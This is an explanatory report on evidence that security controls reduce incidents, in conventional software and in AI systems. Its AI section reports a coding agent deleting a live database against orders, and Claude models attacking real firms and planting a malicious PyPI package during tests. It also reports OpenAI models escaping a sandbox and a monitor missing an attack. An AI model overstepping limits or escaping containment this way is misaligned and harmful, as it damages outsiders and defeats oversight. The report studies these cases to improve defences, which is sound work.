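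Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If flaws last λ years on average, the share that remains after t years is:

share remaining = e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws, which is 7.4 times fewer than when it was new. The longer lifetimes in a wider study of open-source software imply 3.4 times fewer. A team can therefore remove much of the risk by writing new code in a safe language and leaving most of the old code alone.

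Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in about five million lines, and the team caught it before release. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find flaws in it. But even if nine more had been missed, the rate would be 2 per million lines, about 500 times lower than for C and C++.

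The switch to Rust also seems to have saved work. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Preventing flaws may therefore save at least as much work as it takes, even if fixing them late is not especially laborious.

Google has an interest in presenting the switch as a success, since it makes Android and has given the Rust Foundation $1 million. It did caution in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, and it said in 2024 that efforts to make the older code safer may have contributed. Still, Rust is designed to prevent the type of flaw that declined, so a causal link is much more likely here than in Microsoft's case.

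### When better practices go with more flaws

OpenSSF's Scorecard is a free program that checks public software projects for up to 18 security practices, such as reviewing changes before accepting them, and gives each project an overall score out of 10. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with the number of reported security flaws in 2,422 packages from PyPI and npm, which host Python and JavaScript code. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more reported flaws. The individual practices explained at most 12% of the variation in the number of flaws.

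One likely reason is detection bias, which arises when closer scrutiny uncovers more flaws. Suppose two programs each contain 100 flaws. One team finds and reports 10, and the other finds and reports 40. After repairs, the more careful team's program has 60 flaws left and the other has 90, but the more careful team's public record looks four times worse. Popularity may have had the same effect in the study, since more people look for flaws in widely used packages.

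The study included only packages with at least one reported flaw, so it left out any that good practices had kept free of reported flaws. It also compared recent scores with flaws from a package's whole history, so a project that improved its practices after a serious flaw would count as a careful project with a bad record.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) corrected several of these problems. Zahan and Williams studied 146,951 npm packages and counted only flaws that were still open, including those in each package's dependencies. They also adjusted for each project's age, size, popularity, number of contributors and dependencies. This time, higher scores went with fewer open flaws. The result held when they compared high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones.

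The size of the effect is unclear. Zahan and Williams interpret their main result as 1.4 fewer flaws for each extra point, but their type of model normally estimates a percentage change. The overall score also appears to include a check for unfixed flaws. If so, the result is partly circular, because a package with few open flaws would automatically score higher.

The results for individual practices are not circular in this way. Open flaws were less common in projects that had active maintainers, restricted changes to their main code or pinned the versions of outside software. Projects that reviewed code were more likely to have open flaws, which the researchers attribute to better detection.

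Projects with a licence also tended to have fewer open flaws. A licence cannot prevent a programming mistake, so it is probably just a sign of a well-run project. This is selection bias, in which those who adopt a practice already differ from those who don't. The same bias may explain part of the good results for some of the security practices.

### What insurance claims add

Microsoft, Google and the Scorecard researchers all counted flaws rather than attacks. Cyentia's figures suggest that attackers never use most published flaws, so a team could remove many flaws and prevent few incidents. Google argues that removing memory-safety flaws is more valuable because they are more likely than others to be severe and exploited, but its figures do not show how many attacks on Android phones the change prevented.

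Attackers can also get in without exploiting a programming mistake. Pain and Romanosky (2026) write in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that many incidents still result from phishing, weak passwords, unpatched software or badly configured systems. Suppose 60 of every 100 break-ins start with phishing or a stolen password and 40 with a software flaw. If better programming halved the break-ins that use software flaws, 80 of the 100 would still occur.

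Insurance records are closer to what a company wants to know, because most claims follow an actual incident. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims and reports of possible claims. For each security control, the insurance broker calculated:

signal strength = share of firms without the control that had a claim ÷ share of firms with it that had a claim

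A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. The results included:

| Control that firms reported | Signal strength | Share of firms reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce and restore secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers and other devices | 2.23 | 82% |
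| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Marsh McLennan calls the control in the first row "hardening", in the narrow sense of secure settings. Its score is more than five times what it would be if the control made no difference, but only 4% of firms lacked the control. If the 9.6% claim rate across all firms applies to this question, about 8% of firms with the control had a claim, compared with about 45% of those without it. In a sample of 1,000 firms, only 40 would lack the control, and 18 of them would have had a claim. Marsh McLennan doesn't report the number of firms or a margin of error.

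Those few firms probably differed from the rest in other ways too. A company that cannot enforce settings on its own computers may also lack backups, monitoring or enough security staff. Marsh McLennan assessed each control separately and warns that firms tend to adopt them together, so an incident at a firm that lacks several controls makes each of them look more effective.

Some of the other results are hard to explain as direct effects. A target of patching high-severity flaws within a week had a stronger association than the same target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. Perhaps only very careful firms aim to fix the less urgent flaws that quickly.

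Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, scored 0.85 when firms reported it for administrator accounts. Taken literally, this would mean it slightly increased risk. It did better, scoring 1.44, when firms used it for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

The questionnaire also relies on firms' own accounts of what they do. For patching, it records only a target, which a firm may miss every month. Firms have a reason to give favourable answers because insurers may refuse to cover those that lack basic controls. But false answers would usually make a control look less effective, because some unprotected firms would be counted as protected. Selection bias is therefore a more likely explanation than false answers for hardening's high score.

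Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice and planned to use these results in a product that estimates clients' losses. It has a commercial reason to show that its questionnaire predicts claims, but also a reason to make those predictions accurate.

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) again lists hardening among the leading controls. It also covers endpoint detection and response, software that watches for and reacts to suspicious activity. Each additional 25% of computers running this software was associated with a 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. A steady improvement as coverage grows is better evidence than a comparison of firms with and without a control, but careful firms may also install the software more widely.

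Firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mostly prepare staff for the aftermath of a breach, so this result may partly reflect how careful those firms were in general.

### A certificate and 92% fewer claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for basic controls, including secure settings, prompt updates and limits on access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than others. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister cited the same figure and said officials could now "prove" the scheme's benefits. An earlier NCSC estimate was 80%, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials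 impact evaluation report* (2024).

This insurance comparison cannot prove that the certificate caused the difference, because the organisations that chose to apply were probably more interested in security than the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible.

An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they have a certificate. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, then 2.8% of certified firms and 7.6% of uncertified firms will claim. Certified firms would be 63% less likely to claim even though the certificate had no effect.

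The type of insurance may also matter, because a firm that gets free cover with its certificate might forget about it and never claim. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey in which nearly a third of respondents did not know about any free risk-management services in their cyber policies.

The government also published an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). CyberSmart reports that 80% of the organisations surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This figure reflects respondents' opinions rather than a count of incidents.

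Everyone publicising these figures has a stake in the scheme. The government created it, the insurer provides the cover that comes with it, and CyberSmart sells services to companies that want certification. The controls are sensible, and a 92% difference is large enough that it may well include a real benefit. But these data cannot separate the effect of the controls from the caution of the firms that chose them.

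### Which controls have the best support?

Of the early measures, writing new code in memory-safe languages has the strongest evidence. The number of flaws fell substantially, memory-safety flaws declined as expected, and the reason is well understood. But the benefit is limited to that type of flaw. Rust, for example, would not prevent an access-control mistake that gives every customer access to everyone's orders.

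Enforcing secure settings automatically has the strongest link to fewer incidents, followed by managing administrator rights centrally. Quick patching and security software on computers also have fairly consistent support. The size of these effects is uncertain because the best figures come from one broker's clients. The evidence for multifactor authentication is weaker than its reputation suggests, and supports using it everywhere that matters.

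Firms apply most of these controls when they deploy and operate software. A firm can enforce secure settings on software it bought, even if the developers were careless. The insurance data therefore support hardening in NIST's narrow sense much more strongly than they support early security work in general.

Microsoft's SDL comes closest to testing security work across the whole lifecycle, but its before-and-after counts are among the weakest evidence. None of the studies tracked products from early security work through to incident counts. The three-step argument is plausible for particular flaws and controls, but the evidence from ordinary software does not establish that adding security work at every stage reduces incidents.

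## Has lifecycle security been shown to reduce incidents in AI systems?

Lifecycle security controls may well prevent incidents, but no published study appears to have compared incident rates at organisations that secure every stage of an AI system's life with rates at similar organisations that do not. There also seems to be no such comparison for any single AI control, such as model signing or a guardrail.

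One paper, *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), compares incident rates under weak and layered controls, but only in a computer simulation. It estimates the chance of an incident affecting outsiders at about 2.5% with weak controls. Layered controls had the lowest rate in all 300 variations of the simulation's settings. However, the inputs are assumptions, so the result depends on how accurate they are. The simulation is more useful for identifying which inputs matter most and therefore need better data.

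Evidence from real incidents is more informative. Experiments that recreate incidents provide the strongest such evidence, followed by detailed investigations, surveys of breached firms, and collections of reported problems.

### Rebuilding incidents without their cause

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. According to reports, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

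*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation using two offline copies of the situation. In the first, running the software's tests wiped the live database. The second differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions in the first copy and in none of the 15 sessions in the second.

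The researchers did the same for other incidents, and measured the effect of each suspected cause, or hazard, as:

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without the hazard)

In 108 replications of 96 incidents, agents using five current models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

The figure without the hazard is low partly because the researchers used only replications in which removing the hazard prevented even a reckless agent from causing the harm. The experiment is good evidence that separating the databases would have prevented the deletion. It doesn't show how many companies have such hazards, or how many of those hazards a hardening framework would find.

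In Wang and colleagues' tests of defences, the five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data had come from. Checks that looked for particular wording in an action did worse, because rephrased attacks got through. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 2% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the models caused harm in 83–98% of sessions. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a company that knows its tests can wipe the live database would do better to separate the tests from that database.

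Of the 72 incidents in the study that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent ran into an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Prompt injection filters would not have helped, because there was no injected instruction to find. The true share of incidents without an attacker could be lower, since companies may be more willing to discuss an accident than a break-in.

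### Test systems connected to the internet by mistake

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened while Anthropic was testing its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

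In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

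Several controls were missing. Nobody had properly checked that the test environment was sealed, no monitor could stop a run in progress, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which was in place but failed. Some victims had weaknesses, including weak passwords and pages that required no login. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

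In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It had first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but after further tests it concluded that the models had also ignored evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A better-behaved model might therefore have caused less harm even with the connection open.

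Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is convincing, because the models reached the outside systems through the open connection. A hardening framework could have supplied the missing check. NSA and CISA guidance already recommended isolation, and the checklist for the support assistant includes a test for it, which is to try to reach an outside website from inside the container, though someone still has to run that test before every exercise.

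Software that scans only the model would have been less useful. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, partly because none included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because it classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning. These results may be optimistic because Anthropic already knew what the attacks looked like.

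Isolation can also fail when it is in place. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. The models then entered Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI would have counted as protected in a survey that recorded only whether companies isolate their tests.

### Attacks on AI serving software

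Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on one's own machines. On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker using somebody's Ollama server to make decisions for an automated hacking program. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools*, the server was open to the internet and required no credentials, so the attacker did not need to exploit a new software flaw.

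The deployment lacked access control, which OpenSSF's white paper recommends for model serving. A firewall that accepted connections only from the company's own application would have kept the attacker out. A scanner such as garak tests only a model's output, so it would not have provided this protection.

Attackers constantly look for such servers. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* describes attacks that the security company GreyNoise recorded on decoy servers. The 91,000 figure is a count of attempts on decoys that no business depended on, so it can't be turned into an incident rate.

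Credential checks can fail even when they are in place. Cyber Security News (2026) reported in August that attackers were exploiting flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models. One flaw could let an attacker reach an agent's tools with a one-character token instead of a valid credential. A program such as Dependency-Track could have warned users only after the flaw was public. Keeping the gateway off the open internet would have helped even before anyone knew about the flaw.

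In most of these cases, the missing or broken control was ordinary: separate databases, network isolation or a working login. But investigators who look hard enough can find a missing control after almost any incident, and many companies without incidents may lack the same control.

### Why 92% of victims is not a measure of risk

The annual data breach survey that the Ponemon Institute carries out for IBM has the same problem on a larger scale. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches* (Joos, 2026) reports that 92% of the firms with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. In about one in five, the attacker got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Whether the firm used an open-source or a proprietary model made almost no difference.

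The 92% figure is weaker evidence for access controls than it appears, because the survey cannot show how common inadequate controls were among firms that had no breach. All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) dates the breaches to between March 2025 and February 2026.

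Suppose that 100 of 10,000 firms have an AI incident in a year, and 92 of those 100 lacked adequate controls. The meaning of that figure depends on how many of the 10,000 lacked them:

| Share of all firms without adequate controls | Incident rate without controls | Incident rate with controls | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.84% | 0.16% | 11.5 times as high without controls |
| 80% | 1.15% | 0.40% | 2.9 times as high without controls |
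| 92% | 1.00% | 1.00% | No difference |
| 97% | 0.95% | 2.67% | 2.8 times as high with controls |

Firms that use AI heavily might be more likely both to install access controls and to attract attackers, so the last row would not mean that access controls cause incidents.

Comparing one year's survey with the next does not show whether controls reduce incidents. Among firms with AI-related breaches, the share without proper access controls fell from 97% in one edition (ASIS International, *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*) to 92% in the next. Over the same period, incidents involving firms' own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026). The rise more likely reflects firms' greater use of AI than an effect of the improved controls.

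The 92% figure also comes from a small sample. If 21% of the 602 organisations had an AI-related incident, that is about 126 firms, of which only about 10 had adequate controls. Firms may also judge their controls more harshly after a breach. IBM could make the survey much more useful by asking the same questions of similar firms that had not been breached.

### Which problems developers report and fix

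Developers' own discussions offer a different kind of evidence, about what goes wrong before anybody is necessarily harmed. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. They then read a sample of 753 and labelled the problems and fixes in each:

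| Area | Times a problem appeared | Times a fix appeared |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

About 16% of the problems involved models or data, but less than 6% of the fixes were in those areas. Developers often worked around a flaw by changing the prompt or filtering the output, without changing the model. The data fixes consisted of removing personal details from records and adding guardrails.

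The columns do not give repair rates, because one discussion could receive several labels and a fix in one area could solve a problem in another. For example, developers proposed stricter input checks in ordinary code to handle images altered to deceive a model.

Nguyen and colleagues also define security broadly. The largest group of problems, with 325 mentions, was incompatible software, such as a program that crashed on an unfamiliar file type. Unsafe model loading, which PickleBall and safetensors address, came up 85 times. About 13% of the discussions the classifier picked for the sample were not about security, and the researchers removed them before counting.

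The study did not track whether projects with more fixes had fewer incidents. It suggests that few open-source developers were applying security controls to models and training data, although the researchers chose their projects in January 2025 and practice may have improved since. If few teams apply these controls, researchers will have trouble finding enough teams to test whether the controls work.

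### What incident databases record about causes

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers build mainly from news reports, is one of the largest public collections of AI incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives its size as 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports. Many of these incidents have little to do with hardening. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 and found that 61% involved people misusing AI, 27% involved unreliable outputs and 5% involved supply-chain problems.

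The database has an optional scheme for recording technical causes, but news stories rarely contain enough detail to establish them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases mostly hold high-level information. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually changing a number, date or model name. In one case, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

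Explanations of an incident can also change after a database entry about it appears. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the Anthropic incidents to misconfigured test environments. The entry is dated 1 September, and shortly afterwards Anthropic added a fourth incident and placed more blame on the models. In the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a contributor warns that the organisation's reporting framework lacks information that security teams need.

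Some collections count vulnerabilities as incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a collection of 7,714 "incidents", of which the researchers could classify 6,639. About 95% of those came from public lists of software vulnerabilities. A flaw that a company fixed before anyone exploited it could therefore count as an incident.

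*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records whether anyone suffered real harm, and found that someone did in 184 of its 487 records, or 38%. That share depends mostly on how each event became public. Of the 92 accidents without an attacker, 87 caused harm, compared with only two of the 199 weaknesses that researchers had reported responsibly to developers. If researchers reported more weaknesses next year, the share with real harm would fall even if AI systems were no safer.

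The registry has fields for guardrails and whether an attacker got past them, which is close to what a study of security controls would need. But public sources so rarely included this information that Kumar and colleagues left these fields out of their analysis. They state that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to collect better information directly from companies. In August 2026, it published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which it says would turn "recurring failures into shared, evidence-based controls". According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, monitoring, human operations and outside software.

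Members would have to report an AI system that accessed another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator became suspicious. They would also have to report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore have to report an incident even if its model had mistaken its environment for a simulation, as Anthropic's models had according to their own output.

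If the support assistant revealed one customer's address to another, the company would keep the prompts, tool calls and permissions involved. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report to the exchange. It would normally publish a preliminary account within 30 days and, according to Axios, give an update on repairs within 90 days. Investigators could then establish whether the database had checked the customer's login, a detail that a news report would probably leave out.

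Companies may still withhold damaging details. The proposal offers no formal legal protection to those that disclose them, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. An NVIDIA executive told Axios there had been very little resistance, but NVIDIA helped write the draft.

Even complete reports would not be enough to tell whether controls reduce incidents. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, and Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen. If half of SAFE's reports came from companies without a sandbox, nobody could interpret that figure without knowing how many companies in total had no sandbox. SAFE could fill this gap by asking every member for a yearly return listing its AI systems, controls and incidents, even if it had no incidents. The Linux Foundation's outline does not mention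 such a return.

### How large a real test would have to be

The most direct test would give a hardening framework to a randomly chosen half of a large group of firms and count incidents in both halves for a year. Random choice matters because it prevents the selection bias that weakens the insurance data. The number of firms needed in each half is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

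Here p₁ is the share of firms that have an incident without the framework, and p₂ is the share that have one with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a framework with no effect would appear to have one in about 5% of trials. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five.

Suppose the framework cuts the yearly rate from 4% to 2%. The part in square brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0196 = 0.058, and the difference squared is 0.0004. The formula gives about 1,140 firms in each group, or 2,280 in all. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. Nobody knows the true rates, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

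| Yearly rate without the framework | Yearly rate with it | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | About 420 |
| 4% | 2% | About 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | About 5,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

The third row also applies to the first example if only half of the firms given the framework install it. That group's average rate would be 3% instead of 2%, and the trial would need almost five times as many firms.

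Detection bias could also hide a real benefit. If firms without the framework had twice as many incidents but noticed only half of them, while firms with it noticed all of theirs, both groups would report the same rate. Outside investigators would therefore have to look for incidents the same way in both groups. This is a practical concern, since some organisations failed to notice Claude's intrusions.

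### Staggered adoption

A cheaper design would use a rollout that was already planned. For example, an insurer about to require a hardening framework from all its clients could introduce the requirement in stages and choose at random which firms go first. The firms still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

The firms still waiting to adopt the framework are essential for comparison because the number of attacks may change. Suppose the framework halves a firm's risk, but attacks increase so that the yearly risk for unprotected firms rises from 4% to 6%. A firm that adopts the framework between the two years goes from 4% to 3%. Comparing it with firms still waiting in the second year, 3% against 6%, correctly shows that the framework halves the risk. Comparing the firm's own risk before and after adoption would show a reduction of only a quarter.

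Staggered adoption saves money mainly because the insurer already has the clients and records their claims. It still needs many observations. Following 760 firms for three years would give the same 2,280 firm-years as the one-year trial, but the study would probably need more, because results from the same firm in different years are not fully independent and the two groups would rarely be equal in size. The Open Secure AI Alliance, with about 120 members, would need 19 years to collect even 2,280 firm-years. A large insurer or cloud provider could collect them much sooner, but it would have to avoid letting the most careful firms choose to go first.
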